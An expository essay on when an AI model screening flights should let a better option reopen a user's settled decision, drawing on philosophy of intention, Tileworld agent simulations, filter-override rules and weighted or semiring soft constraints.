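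The same structure can occur without temptation. In his lecture notes, *Strength of Will*, Holton (2009) describes a ship under attack from somewhere within a 30-degree arc. The defender could calculate the attacker's exact position and fire one missile, but decides to fire a barrage across the whole arc because other attacks are coming and will need attention. A recalculation just before firing would favour the single missile. The decision to fire a barrage was still good, because it was meant to save the time that calculation would take.

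Sometimes reconsidering a settled decision is itself a failure, even if the person ends up sticking to it. Suppose two people agree to do each other an unpleasant favour, and one goes first. The other already has what they wanted, but we expect them to do their part without reconsidering. If they think about backing out and decide against it, they have still had what Holton calls "one thought too many". He allows exceptions, such as when something far more important comes up.

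In a review of Holton's book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Carl Ginet suggests a test for telling ordinary resolutions from the toxin case. Someone who makes an ordinary resolution thinks a later change of mind would be a mistake, so it makes sense for them to hope they won't reconsider. But someone who plans to drink the toxin thinks a later change of mind would be correct. Ginet uses this difference to explain why it is rational to form the first intention but not the second.

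The test also separates some of the wedding traveller's constraints. When they gave up Airline X, they may well have thought that any future urge to take a cheap seat on it would be a mistake. They probably didn't think the same about wanting to pay $530 for a nonstop flight when they typed "$500".

### What changes when an assistant does the searching

Bratman and Holton mostly discuss people who search and choose for themselves. Applying their arguments to an assistant that screens options for someone else is an inference, and the result differs for each reason to keep a plan.

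The argument from limited computing becomes much weaker when a machine can easily evaluate every option. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, explains that such a machine gains nothing by filtering options first. He describes simulations by Kinny and Georgeff in which agents that never reconsidered a goal before completing it did best when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time on rethinking. When the world changed very fast, agents that reconsidered constantly did best. If rethinking takes almost no time, the agents that never reconsider lose their advantage. Cariani warns that not all planning is like this, citing steering a conversation and finishing a partly developed work of art. But comparing four flights is easy, so an assistant can't justify ignoring D on the grounds that it had too many flights to consider.

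An assistant makes searching easier, but the user's attention is still limited. Bratman's theatregoer heard about one string quartet by chance, whereas an assistant could find every concert in the city that evening. It could also check fares every minute until the traveller boards, and if it reported each small improvement, the traveller would have little time for anything else. But an assistant can also take over some of the work of changing a plan, such as moving a hotel booking, so some changes that weren't worth the trouble for the theatregoer would be worth it for someone with a good assistant.

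When a plan changes, an assistant can't take over the adjustments that other people have to make. Say a traveller has booked a flight, and a cousin has agreed to collect them from the airport after work. A new flight then appears that is $20 cheaper and lands two hours earlier. The assistant can switch the ticket in seconds, but the cousin would have to leave work early. Millgram complains that mobile phones have already got people used to rearranging their plans almost by the minute, which is hard on anyone they fail to meet for lunch. Assistants that always look for improvements could make this worse. Users might save a little money with each switch, while their friends learn not to count on them.

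The promise to the sister is a stronger case. If Holton is right about reciprocal agreements, something similar probably holds for promises like this one. In that case, an assistant that suggests C invites the user to have one thought too many, and the suggestion is inappropriate even if the user immediately rejects it.

Resolutions carry over too, but an assistant can protect them in a way that a person can't. Holton says that by the time someone is deciding whether to reconsider, it is too late, because they are already reconsidering. An assistant can look at Airline X's flights and check whether anything relevant to the resolution has changed, without the user seeing the flights or reconsidering. But if it lists D next to A and highlights the $130 saving, it reopens the question for the user.

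Bratman makes a conjecture about machines that might seem to settle how strict an assistant should be. Someone designing a planning machine, he suggests, could give it whatever habits work best in the long run, without requiring it to reconsider in obvious cases. The designer is not in the awkward position of valuing a rule for its results and then following it when the results are clearly bad. (DeHelian and McClennen saw no need for different standards for people and machines.)

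But Bratman had in mind a machine that carries out its own plans. The wedding assistant serves a person who can ask why it hid a flight they would obviously have wanted, and "the policy works well on average" is an unsatisfying answer. The assistant's screening also affects whether Bratman's restriction ever applies, since a better option can only be obvious to someone who knows about it. If the assistant hides every Airline X flight and all news about the airline, the traveller may keep a rule for years that they would drop at once if they knew the facts. But showing everything undermines the habits that make plans stable. So the assistant has reason to watch for changes that bear on the decision, even while it hides ordinary fares.

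### Two ways to give up an airline

"I've given them up" could describe a resolution against temptation. Perhaps the traveller booked Airline X five times in three years because the fares were low, regretted it each time, and finally resolved to stop. They knew they would see more low fares, which is why they needed a resolution. D's $350 fare is the kind of offer they expected, so it gives them no new reason to reconsider, and an assistant that advertises it is working against them. Holton's example of going without water suggests that there is some limit to how far a resolution should resist reconsideration. But that resolution was trivial as well as unexpectedly hard to keep, and a large discount would make the traveller's resolution unexpectedly hard to keep without making it trivial.

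The same words could also describe a boycott. Another traveller gave up Airline X to support its cabin crew in a pay dispute, but the crew's union has since won and called off the boycott. Holton thinks people have grounds for reconsidering an intention when a change in circumstances has defeated its purpose. Avoiding D would cost this traveller an extra $130 and help nobody, so hiding D is probably over-filtering.

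Many real cases are less clear. The traveller with the resolution might read that Airline X has become much better at handling bags, which bears on why they gave up the airline. According to Holton, someone who drops a resolution because they now think it rested on a false premise is not weak-willed, even if the new belief is unreasonable. He makes an exception for beliefs that are just rationalisations brought on by the temptation. In *We don't torture* (2017), Holton argues that moral resolutions help people overcome such rationalisations. A boycotter can rationalise too, for example by deciding that a dispute is practically over because the fare is so low.

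Holton doesn't discuss assistants, but his argument suggests that an assistant should keep news about the reasons for a decision separate from the tempting offer. It could tell the boycotter about the settlement when it happens and ask whether they still want to avoid the airline, without mentioning any fares. If it waits until D is on the screen, it will be hard for either of them to tell whether the settlement or the $130 changed the boycotter's mind.

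## When should a better option reopen a settled decision?

An assistant that hides Airline X's ordinary fares but watches for news about the airline needs a rule for what to let through. AI researchers met a similar problem in the 1980s, when they wanted robots that could stick to a plan without ignoring everything else that happened. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned Bratman's theory of intention into a design for such a robot but left the exact rule open. Later researchers proposed several rules, mostly for a simple simulated world.

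### How an option gets through

In the 1988 design, a robot has beliefs, desires and plans, and its plans have gaps. It may intend to buy a book today without having decided which route to take to the shop or which credit card to use. The program's means-end reasoner proposes ways to fill these gaps. Its opportunity analyser proposes options when something changes in the robot's surroundings, whether or not they serve an existing plan. If the wedding traveller had such a program, the means-end reasoner would propose a search for Friday flights, and the opportunity analyser would flag a sudden sale.

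The compatibility filter checks whether every proposed option is consistent with the robot's existing plans. Spending all one's cash at lunch is inconsistent with a plan to pay cash for a book, but not with a plan that leaves the method of payment open. The more detailed a plan is, the more options the filter removes. A traveller who has only decided to arrive on Friday has ruled out C, and one who has also given up Airline X has ruled out D as well.

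The filter has to be much quicker than weighing the options, or it would save no time, so it may use a rough test, such as whether two activities overlap. Bratman and colleagues call a filter "leaky" if it lets through some options that conflict with the plan, and "clogged" if it blocks some that don't. An assistant that checked only the name on the ticket would have a leaky filter, because it would let through flights that Airline X operates for other carriers. If it removed every fare above $500 without subtracting the traveller's $50 voucher, its filter would be clogged.

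The filter override runs in parallel with the compatibility filter. It is a set of conditions under which an option deserves consideration even though it conflicts with a plan. A compatible option goes on to deliberation, where the robot weighs the competing options, whether or not it meets these conditions. An incompatible option goes no further unless it meets at least one of them. If it does, the robot suspends the conflicting part of the plan and weighs that part against the option, though it may still decide to keep the plan.

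### A robot with a spare tube

Bratman and colleagues classify what can happen to an option, and illustrate the incompatible cases with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie has to fix a terminal with a faulty display. It assumes the picture tube has burned out, plans to replace it, and brings a new one. This table combines their two tables and adds Rosie's cases.

| Situation | Compatible with the plan? | Triggers the override? | Does deliberation change the plan, or would it have? | Is the change worth the time? | Rosie's case |
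|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | no | yes | yes | yes | The contrast is off, so Rosie turns it up and keeps the tube. |
| 1b | no | yes | yes | no | Repairing the old tube is slightly better than replacing it, but working that out takes too long. |
| 2 | no | yes | no | – | The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon, so Rosie replaces it as planned. |
| 3 | no | no | no | – | Rosie ignores a spare tube that it finds there, and its own is better. |
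| 4a | no | no | yes | yes | The spare is slightly better, and a comparison would have been easy. |
| 4b | no | no | yes | no | The spare is slightly better, but a comparison would have kept Rosie from important work. |
| 5 | yes | makes no difference | either | – | – |

Rosie, the robot, is cautious when an incompatible option triggers the override and bold when it doesn't. Caution is worthwhile in case 1a but not in 1b or 2. Boldness is worthwhile in cases 3 and 4b but not in 4a. In 4b Rosie uses the worse tube, but Bratman and colleagues don't count this against the design, because comparing the tubes would have taken more effort than the better tube was worth.

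An override that too often leads to cases like 4a is too bold. It makes the assistant over-filter, for example by hiding B from a traveller who would have chosen it in two seconds. An override that too often leads to 1b and 2 is too cautious and makes the assistant under-filter. The assistant might then show D to a traveller who has to reconsider Airline X before turning D down.

Under-filtering can do more harm than Rosie's excess caution, which only wastes time. Under the classification, a change of plan is an improvement if properly functioning deliberation recommends it. Suppose a traveller who resolved to avoid Airline X sees option D, thinks it over, books it and regrets it. This looks like 1a, a case where caution helped, unless we say that temptation kept the traveller's deliberation from functioning properly. Rosie has no temptations, so the problem doesn't arise in the repair shop.

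### Why some errors are unavoidable

A perfect override would let through an option that conflicts with a settled decision only when deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change. Bratman and colleagues point out that a robot with such an override might as well skip deliberation and adopt every option that got through. An override is useful because it is quicker than deliberation, but a quick test will sometimes be wrong.

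Making the test stricter or looser reduces one error but increases the other. If tubes are very expensive, it may be a good policy for Rosie to think again whenever an alternative to replacing one comes up, even though this will sometimes waste time on an old tube that isn't worth saving. A stricter test would waste less time, but Rosie would throw away more tubes that it should have kept. If the tubes hardly differ, Rosie may do better to ignore spares and occasionally miss a slightly better one. A more informative test could reduce both errors.

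An assistant that can compare four flights in an instant still has to rely on an imperfect test, because it doesn't know what the traveller would conclude about Airline X after thinking it over. It can guess, or it can ask, which reopens the question.

Bratman and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a robot might eventually adjust its own override, raising the thresholds if it notices that it is spending too much time on fruitless deliberation and lowering them if it notices too many missed opportunities. An assistant would get one-sided feedback, because the traveller can complain about seeing D but not about a flight they never saw. If it learned only from complaints, it would probably hide more and more options.

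### Points, clocks and estimates

Pollack and Ringuette (1990) built a simulation called Tileworld to test designs of this kind. A robot moves around a grid and earns points by pushing tiles into holes, which appear and disappear as it works. The grid is an abstract version of an office in which a robot delivers messages. Their override reopens the robot's current plan if

*score of the new hole − score of the current hole > v*

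where the experimenter chooses *v*. The higher *v* is, the more firmly the robot sticks to its plan, and a *v* of minus infinity sends every option to deliberation. The robot can see the scores at no cost. Deliberation may be more demanding, and in one version the robot works out the following value for each hole:

*score ÷ (distance from robot to hole + 2 × total distance from the hole to the tiles it needs)*

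Suppose the robot is heading for a 6-point hole that is 3 steps away and needs one tile, which lies 2 steps from the hole. The value is 6 ÷ (3 + 4), or 0.86. If *v* is 2, a new 9-point hole triggers the override. If that hole is 10 steps away and its tile is 4 steps from it, its value is only 9 ÷ (10 + 8), or 0.5. The robot keeps its current goal and has wasted the time it spent reconsidering, as in situation 2. Now suppose a 5-point hole opens one step away, with a tile one step from it. Its value is 5 ÷ (1 + 2), or 1.67, almost twice that of the current goal, but the robot never considers it because the override depends only on the score.

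Cariani, whose paper reviews these rules, objects that this one is too closely tied to Tileworld. He imagines a robot that wants to reach 100 points as soon as possible. It has 99 and is heading for a 5-point hole when a 1-point hole opens right next to the robot. The new hole would get the robot to 100 sooner, but a robot following the rule would ignore it because it is worth fewer points.

Cariani raises two objections to the obvious repair, which is to compare how desirable the two options are overall. The first is that a gap of 20 in desirability means nothing until someone specifies the scale, as with a gap of 20 degrees in temperature. He can fix that by setting a threshold for each scale. The more serious objection is that working out overall desirability is the job of deliberation, so this override would take about as much effort as the deliberation it is supposed to spare the robot.

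In Kinny and Georgeff's 1991 simulations, robots that stuck to their plans did better when the world changed slowly, and robots that constantly reconsidered did better when it changed quickly. The robots reconsidered on a schedule, some at every tick, some after a set number of ticks, and some only after finishing their current plan. Cariani finds such schedules too crude because the passage of time doesn't itself make a plan worth reconsidering. A robot heading for a 7-point hole can ignore a 2-point hole, however long ago it last reconsidered, but should perhaps take a 9-point hole more seriously.

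Reviewing a decision on a fixed schedule does have one advantage for people that it doesn't have for robots. If an assistant asks every January whether the traveller still wants to avoid Airline X, the question doesn't come with a tempting fare attached, because its timing doesn't depend on what is on offer.

Later experiments complicate the finding about slow and fast worlds. In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack returned to the original kind of filter and made Tileworld harder because the first version had given robots very little to deliberate about. The robots now had to watch their fuel, could build stockpiles as well as fill holes, and scored more for tiles that matched a hole's shape. Pollack ran 51 trials of 80,000 ticks for each combination of 14 degrees of commitment and 11 rates of change.

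The most committed robot outscored the least committed one on average at every rate of change, though the difference was not statistically reliable in the slowest and fastest worlds. Its advantage grew as the world sped up, peaked at moderate rates and then shrank. Pollack explains that in slow worlds, few new options appear and the robot usually has time to think about them, so filtering saves little time. In faster worlds filtering saves more time, but missed opportunities also do more harm.

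Constant reconsideration is therefore not always the best policy in a fast-changing world. Pollack's kind of filter has an override for options that look important at first sight, while Kinny and Georgeff's steadfast robots reconsidered nothing until they had finished. This difference may explain why commitment held up better in Pollack's fast worlds, though the two versions of Tileworld also differed in other ways.

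Schut and Wooldridge (2001), in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, had the robot estimate whether deliberating would be worthwhile. They treat deliberation as one more action, and its value is the improvement it is likely to bring minus the cost of the time it takes. The robot deliberates if this value is positive and otherwise carries on with its plan. Since an exact calculation would take too long, their Tileworld robot uses a rough substitute and carries on as long as

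*distance to the current hole < average distance to a square on the grid ÷ estimated number of new holes*

A robot 4 steps from its goal keeps going if the average distance is 10 and one new hole has probably appeared since it last deliberated. With five new holes, the right-hand side falls to 2 and the robot stops to deliberate, because one of the new holes may well be closer than its current goal.

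Schut and Wooldridge compared this adaptive robot with a steadfast one and a constant reconsiderer in a simpler world where a robot scored just by reaching a hole. They ran 25 trials of 15,000 steps, varied the rate of change from 1 to 80, and made planning take between zero and four steps. When planning took no time, the adaptive robot scored highest at every rate of change. The steadfast robot outscored the constant reconsiderer up to a rate of about 28, but not beyond it. When planning took four steps, the constant reconsiderer's score fell the most, because it planned again after every move. The adaptive robot then scored about as well as the steadfast one, but with far fewer moves.

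Schut and Wooldridge gave the adaptive robot the rate at which holes appear in advance, but an assistant has no comparable figure for how often the reasons behind a user's decisions change. Cariani, discussing a later version of the same formula, doubts that it is a good estimate of the value of deliberating. The formula leaves out how much the holes are worth and how close the new ones are. Schut and Wooldridge describe the robot as reasoning about its own reasoning, but Cariani thinks it is just running a simple test on its surroundings.

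Work on language models suggests one possible explanation for why sticking to a plan sometimes helped even when planning carried no penalty. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) told the model Llama-3.3-70B to write a new plan at fixed intervals while it explored a partly hidden network or played Crafter, a survival game inspired by Minecraft. The model did better when it planned at an intermediate frequency than when it planned at every step or never. The paper lists instability as a drawback of planning, alongside computation and delay. An agent that keeps producing new and imperfect plans may double back or switch between subgoals, and extra computing power doesn't by itself prevent that.

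Paglieri and colleagues then trained a smaller model to decide when to plan, by rewarding progress in the game and penalizing the length of each plan. Other designers set the rule by hand. The agent in *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (2025) makes a new plan when a "staleness score", which measures how far the situation has moved since the last plan, reaches a threshold. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) treats each opportunity to replan as a separate decision and limits how much text and time the replanning may use. These rules help an agent use its own time well, but a user who has settled a question needs a rule that also considers what they settled and why.

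### Cariani's rule

Cariani wants a rule that works for any task, is precise enough to program, and costs almost nothing to run. He starts from the point that an option's desirability depends on several factors, which he calls determinants, and that an agent knows some of them immediately. A Tileworld robot can see what a hole is worth and how far away it is, even if it takes some effort to combine the two. On Cariani's proposal, an incompatible option reopens a decision if it is much better than the current plan on at least one factor of this kind:

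*dᵢ(new option) − dᵢ(current plan) > τᵢ*

Here *dᵢ* measures an option on factor *i*, and *τᵢ* is the threshold for that factor. Different factors can have different thresholds, so a robot might reconsider for 3 extra points or for a hole that is 10 steps closer. In Cariani's example, a robot is heading for a 5-point hole when a 7-point hole appears. The difference is 2, so the robot reconsiders if its threshold for points is below 2. Pollack and Ringuette's rule is the special case in which points are the only factor. For the robot with 99 points, Cariani can add reaching 100 as a separate factor.

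Factors that would take work to establish don't count, however important they are. Otherwise the robot could spend too long deciding whether to deliberate. The new option must also be an answer to a question that the current plan already settles, such as which hole to fill next. If the plan hasn't settled the question, the option stays filtered out until the question comes up during ordinary planning. Cariani's case for his rule is theoretical, and he calls for simulations that compare it with its rivals.

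### What the rule does with option D

The wedding traveller hasn't chosen a flight yet, so the natural flight to compare D with under the rule is A, the only one that passes strict screening. Price is the obvious factor to compare, because an assistant can check it with almost no effort. The table shows which excluded flights would pass at two thresholds.

| Option | Saving compared with A | Threshold of $100 | Threshold of $150 |
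|---|---|---|---|
| B | −$50 | stays hidden | stays hidden |
| C | $180 | gets through | gets through |
| D | $130 | gets through | stays hidden |

With a threshold of $100, the rule reopens the decision about Airline X. Raising the threshold to $150 keeps that decision settled but still shows C, which would break the promise to the sister. A traveller with a flexible budget would be glad to see B, but the rule shows it only if the threshold is below −$50, and then it shows C and D as well.

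Adding the number of stops as a second factor doesn't help, because B, C and D are all nonstop and a threshold that admits one of them admits all three. Different thresholds wouldn't help either. Wherever B is better than A, C and D are better than A by at least as much, so a rule based only on improvements can't admit B and exclude the other two.

Cariani could reply that an option that gets through the override is only considered in deliberation, and that C would be rejected at that stage because deliberation takes the rehearsal into account. This is a good reply if the assistant does the weighing itself and never mentions C, since the only downside is a fraction of a second of computing. It is less convincing for D. An assistant that weighs D's price against the traveller's dislike of Airline X is treating a settled decision as a mere dislike, and may well choose D. If it leaves the weighing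 to the traveller, it has to present the kind of offer that a resolution against Airline X was meant to help the traveller resist.

The factor that is easiest to check may also be the one most likely to tempt the traveller. Airlines advertise their fares in large type, but their baggage-handling records are harder to find. A rule for reopening resolutions based on whatever is easiest to see will therefore tend to reopen them at the wrong time.

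Checking one factor at a time can screen out the better option even when temptation plays no part. Suppose the assistant shows a new flight only if it saves at least $100 or at least three hours of travel time. It would hide a flight that saves $95 and two and a half hours, but show one that saves $105 and involves a night on an airport floor. The user will count that night against the second flight, but won't know the first one exists.

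One remedy is to let the threshold depend on which constraint the option violates, as well as on the factor. A saving of $50 might then reopen the preference for a nonstop flight, while no saving would reopen the decision to boycott Airline X. Cariani mentions that thresholds could vary with the circumstances or with the agent's psychology, though he doesn't develop the idea. But if price can never reopen the boycott decision, something else must be able to, or the boycotter will keep avoiding the airline after the dispute is over.

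Schut and Wooldridge mention a method that could fill this gap, called rationale-based monitoring, which Veloso, Pollack and Cox developed in 1998. While carrying out a plan, the planner monitors the features of the world that the plan depends on and considers replanning when one of them changes. For the boycotter, the feature would be the state of the pay dispute. For a traveller who gave up Airline X over lost luggage, it would be how often the airline loses bags.

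Like Cariani's rule, this one sets a threshold on a single factor, but it compares the airline's record now with its record when the traveller gave it up, rather than comparing D with A. If Airline X lost 12 bags per 1,000 passengers then and the threshold is an improvement of 6, a fall to 11 changes nothing, while a fall to 4 is a reason to raise the matter. A traveller would rarely bother to look up such figures, but an assistant can do it with little effort, so more factors count as easy to check than in Tileworld.

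Schut and Wooldridge warn that what to monitor depends heavily on the domain. For an assistant, it also depends on why the user made the decision, and the traveller who typed "I've given them up" gave no reason.

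## How can the strictness of a constraint be written down and computed?

A program can screen flights only if the traveller's conditions are written in a form it can compute with. A standard form is the constraint satisfaction problem, which has variables, a domain of possible values for each variable, and constraints that each allow some combinations of values and forbid the rest. For the wedding trip, one variable might be the flight, with the domain A, B, C and D, and another might be the hotel. The rule against Airline X allows flights A, B and C. A rule that the hotel desk must still be open when the traveller lands allows only some pairs of flight and hotel. A solution gives every variable a value without breaking any constraint.

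Each constraint is either met or broken, so a $501 fare breaks a $500 cap just as a $5,000 fare does. If the wish for a nonstop flight is added as a constraint, no flight qualifies, and the program reports the same failure as it would if every flight were late, expensive and with the wrong airline. If the wish is left out, the program doesn't favor a nonstop flight over a one-stop flight that also qualifies. Cooper, de Givry and Schiex (2020) describe the same dilemma in *Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems*. Treating every desirable property as a hard constraint can leave no solution, and ignoring such properties gives solutions that are feasible but unsatisfactory.

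By the early 1990s, researchers had graded constraints by degree of satisfaction, cost, priority and probability, each with its own theory and algorithms. In *Constraint Solving over Semirings*, Bistarelli, Montanari and Rossi (1995) proposed a single framework that could express many of these approaches.

### From two verdicts to many levels

The framework replaces "allowed" and "forbidden" with a set of satisfaction levels. One operation compares levels, and another combines the levels that an option gets from different constraints into an overall level. Mathematicians call this kind of structure a semiring and write it as

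(*A*, +, ×, **0**, **1**)

Here *A* is the set of levels, **0** is the worst level and **1** is the best. The + operation compares levels, so *a* + *b* = *b* means that *b* is at least as good as *a*. The × operation combines them. For example, when the levels are costs, + means "take the smaller", × means "add", **0** is an infinite cost and **1** is a cost of zero.

Bistarelli, Montanari and colleagues (1999), in *Semiring-Based CSPs and Valued CSPs*, explain the rules that these operations follow. The order in which a program combines constraints makes no difference. Combining a level with another never improves it, so an extra constraint can't make an option look better. Combining any level with **1** leaves it unchanged, and combining any level with **0** gives **0**. This last rule allows hard constraints in a soft system. A hard constraint gives every option either **1** or **0**,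 and a single **0** rules an option out regardless of its other levels.

| Kind of constraint | Levels | How levels combine | Best level | Worst level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | allowed, forbidden | forbidden if any is forbidden | allowed | forbidden |
| Fuzzy | numbers from 0 to 1 | take the smallest | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted | costs | add | 0 | infinity |
| Lexicographic | lists of the priorities of broken constraints | merge the lists | empty list | a special "forbidden" level |

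Rossi (2006), in *Positive and Negative Preferences*, illustrates fuzzy constraints with plans for a day out. Fish with white wine gets 1, and meat with white wine gets 0.3. Lunch at one o'clock followed by a swim at two gets 0, while the other combinations of times get 1. A plan gets the lower of its food and time scores, so meat and white wine at noon with a swim at three gets 0.3. If lunch moves to one and the swim to two, the plan gets 0 regardless of the food.

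Cooper and colleagues give an equally small example of weighted constraints. Three variables can each be *a* or *b*, and every *b* costs 1. The first and third variables must match and the second must differ from both, and breaking either rule has an infinite cost. The combination *a*, *b*, *a* therefore costs 1, *b*, *a*, *b* costs 2, and the other six combinations have infinite cost.

Lexicographic constraints work like lexicographic choice. The program counts how many constraints each option breaks at each priority level, then compares the counts from the highest priority down. An option that breaks ten minor constraints therefore beats one that breaks a single major constraint.

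### What the four flights cost

Suppose the assistant uses weighted constraints for the wedding trip. It starts with each flight's price and adds $120 for a change of planes, $1 for each dollar over $500, an infinite penalty for a late arrival, and an amount *w* for flying with Airline X.

| Option | Price | Stop | Over budget | Late arrival | Airline X | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 480 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 600 |
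| B | 530 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 560 |
| C | 300 | 0 | 0 | ∞ | 0 | ∞ |
| D | 350 | 0 | 0 | 0 | *w* | 350 + *w* |

C is ruled out whatever its price. B beats A, the only flight that passed strict screening, by $40. D wins if 350 + *w* is less than 560, that is, if *w* is below $210. Unlike Cariani's rule, penalties can let B through without also letting C and D through, because each penalty is attached to the constraint that the flight breaks.

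The result depends on the penalties. If the traveller would pay less than $80 to avoid a change of planes, A beats B. A also wins if the penalty for each dollar over budget is more than about $2.33. This penalty is added to the price, so the $30 that B costs above the cap counts twice. If the traveller's card has exactly $500 on it, the penalty for going over budget should be infinite, which rules out B. A then wins unless *w* is below $250.

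### The same penalties, three different winners

Even if everyone agrees on the penalties, the ranking depends on how the program combines them. If *w* is $300, adding gives 560 for B, 600 for A and 650 for D.

Now suppose that each flight is only as good as its worst feature, so that the program looks at its single largest cost. For A that is the $480 fare, for B the $530 fare, and for D the $350 fare. D now comes first and B last, which is the exact reverse of the order by total cost. This is fuzzy combination in terms of costs. (Dividing each cost by 1,000 and subtracting the result from 1 gives satisfaction levels of 0.65 for D, 0.52 for A and 0.47 for B. Any other scale on which a higher cost means less satisfaction would produce the same order.)

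If a lexicographic program ranks the airline first, the budget second and the number of stops third, it picks A, because A breaks only the least important constraint.

| Method | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the costs | B | A | D |
| Take the largest cost | D | A | B |
| Compare by priority | A | B | D |

Taking the largest cost ignores the change of planes on A, because $120 is less than the fare. Researchers call this the drowning effect, because the worst feature drowns out the others. Taking the largest cost can still be a reasonable way to combine levels. Bistarelli and colleagues compare fuzzy constraints to egalitarianism, which makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, and weighted constraints to utilitarianism, which maximises total welfare. If each constraint came from a different member of a family travelling together, the fuzzy method would stop the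 program from making one of them miserable to save the others a little money.

The drowning effect also has an advantage over adding penalties, because it ignores repetition. If a traveller writes "cheap, please, nothing expensive", a program that adds penalties may penalise an expensive option twice for the same wish, but one that takes the largest penalty won't. Bistarelli and colleagues prove that no method can both ignore repetition and make every extra violation count, unless the only levels are the best and the worst. Let *a* be a level in between. If repetition makes no difference, *a* combined with *a* is *a*, but if every extra violation counts, the combination must be worse than *a*.

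A program can also leave some flights unranked. Semiring levels don't all have to be comparable, so a level could be a list giving the price, the number of stops and whether the airline is X. One flight is then better than another only if it is at least as good on every item and better on at least one. None of A, B and D is better than another. Nobody has to decide how many dollars a stop is worth, but the traveller still has to choose among three flights, including the one with Airline X.

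### Solvers need numbers

Finding the cheapest combination has become much easier since the 1990s. *Semiring-Based and Valued CSPs Revisited* (Bistarelli, Fargier and colleagues, 2026) describes fast solvers that are guaranteed to find the best solution if they finish. Much of this work concerns weighted constraints. One solver, toulbar2, regularly wins international competitions, and researchers have used these methods to design new proteins, including some that neutralise the virus that causes COVID-19. Four flights are easy to handle, but the general problem is NP-hard, so a trip with many interlocking bookings could still take a long time to optimise.

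Language models can also write the input for such a solver. In *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability*, Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2026) had models turn written requests into code with hard constraints and weighted soft ones. In one example, GPT-5.5 directly answered a request to schedule six computing jobs and put job 1 before job 2, although the instructions required the opposite. The solver found an optimal schedule when the model wrote code for it instead. In some tests, more than 80% of the method's solutions were both feasible and optimal.

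Orvalho and colleagues checked the solutions against their own correct version of each problem, which an assistant booking a flight wouldn't have. The solver guarantees only that its answer is optimal for the problem the model encoded. If the model sets *w* at $100, the solver will prove that D is the best flight, even for a traveller who has sworn never to use Airline X again.

Ordinary language rarely supplies such numbers. In *ASTOR*, Goel, Alimohammadi and Daw (2026) tested how models manage without them, using problems about scheduling hospital nurses. The original problems gave shift requests weights of 1, 2 or 3 and set the penalty for understaffing at 100. Goel and colleagues replaced these numbers with "slightly prefers", "prefers", "strongly prefers" and "far more serious", and the models had to choose their own weights.

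As Goel and colleagues point out, weights of 3, 14, 86 and 1592 would put the phrases in the same order. But the two sets of weights can favour different rosters. Suppose the hospital can satisfy either four nurses who slightly prefer a shift or one who strongly prefers it. With the original weights, the penalty is 4 for disappointing the four and 3 for disappointing the one, so the hospital satisfies the four. With the alternative weights, the penalties are 12 and 86, so it satisfies the one.

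With only the phrases, a model that wrote solver code directly found an optimal roster for 9 of the 15 problems, and its other six rosters were only 1 or 2 penalty points above the optimum. When the researchers supplied the numbers, it found an optimal roster for 14. Its guesses were evidently good enough for most of these rosters, though a hospital's understaffing penalty is so large that no plausible guess would be badly wrong. A wrong guess matters more for Airline X, because the difference between $100 and $300 changes which flight ranks first.

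Goel and colleagues sorted the conditions in their travel problems by wording. "Must" and "avoid" marked hard constraints, "should" and "plan to" marked strong preferences, and "prefer" and "ideally" marked weak ones. They treated unfamiliar expressions as weak preferences and flagged them for review. "I've given them up" contains none of the common cues they list, so under this convention the decision against Airline X would initially count as a weak preference, like "ideally nonstop".

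The ASTOR method has a model write the request in a formal grammar, which ordinary software then converts into solver code. On the travel problems, it turned 17 of 124 preferences into hard constraints and 5 of 116 hard constraints into preferences. Eleven of the 17 overly strict readings did no harm, because an overly strict constraint changes the result only if it removes the best plan. Counting only wrong answers would therefore understate how often the method misread what people wanted.

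Bistarelli and Rossi, in *Semiring-based soft constraints*, note that asking users for every number may be too tedious, and that some people would rather keep their preferences private. They mention machine learning as a way to fill in the missing numbers. They also say the framework is not well suited to conditional preferences, such as white wine with fish but red with meat. A traveller who would pay $560 for a nonstop flight but only $500 for one with a stop can express this as a constraint on price and stops together, but someone still has to work out the number for each combination.

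A number can also mean something other than strictness. Bistarelli and colleagues describe probabilistic constraints, for cases where it is uncertain whether a constraint is part of the real problem at all. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that the traveller still rules out Airline X, a 40% chance that the $500 cap is real, and a 20% chance that "nonstop" is a requirement. Then D has a 30% chance of being acceptable, B 60% and A 80%. (For a flight that breaks several constraints, the program multiplies the chances, assuming that they are independent.)

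Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a solver for weighted constraints can handle these probabilities too. The doubt about Airline X becomes a penalty of −ln(1 − 0.7), or about 1.2. You can't tell from this number whether it measures the assistant's uncertainty or how much the traveller dislikes the airline, yet the two call for different responses. Uncertainty about whether a rule exists is a reason to ask the traveller, while a mild dislike can simply be weighed against the fare.

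### When a large cost works as a prohibition

Programmers often use a large finite penalty in place of infinity. Bistarelli and colleagues show how large it has to be to reproduce a lexicographic order. Constraints at the lowest priority get a weight of 1. Each higher weight is the next lower weight times one more than the number of constraints at that lower priority. With three minor constraints, two medium ones and one major one, the weights are 1, 4 and 12. Breaking all the minor and medium constraints gives a penalty of 3 + 8 = 11, which is still better than the penalty of 12 for breaking the major one.

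These weights only work for a fixed list of constraints, so the program has to recalculate them whenever the list changes. If the user adds a fourth minor wish and the program keeps the old weights, the total penalty for breaking all the lesser constraints is 12, the same as the penalty for breaking the major one.

Prices cause more trouble because they can rise a long way. At *w* = $300, D loses to both A and B. But if those flights sell out and the cheapest remaining alternative has a total cost of $900, D wins by $250 with its total of $650. If the traveller made the rule as a resolution against tempting fares, the program has then broken that resolution for them.

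Goel and colleagues found mistakes of this type. One request listed five equally important wishes for a laptop, with the lower price to break ties. ASTOR added the wishes and the price together and chose a laptop that satisfied three wishes over one that satisfied four. Five of ASTOR's six errors in that set of problems came from letting cost outweigh preferences that should have come first.

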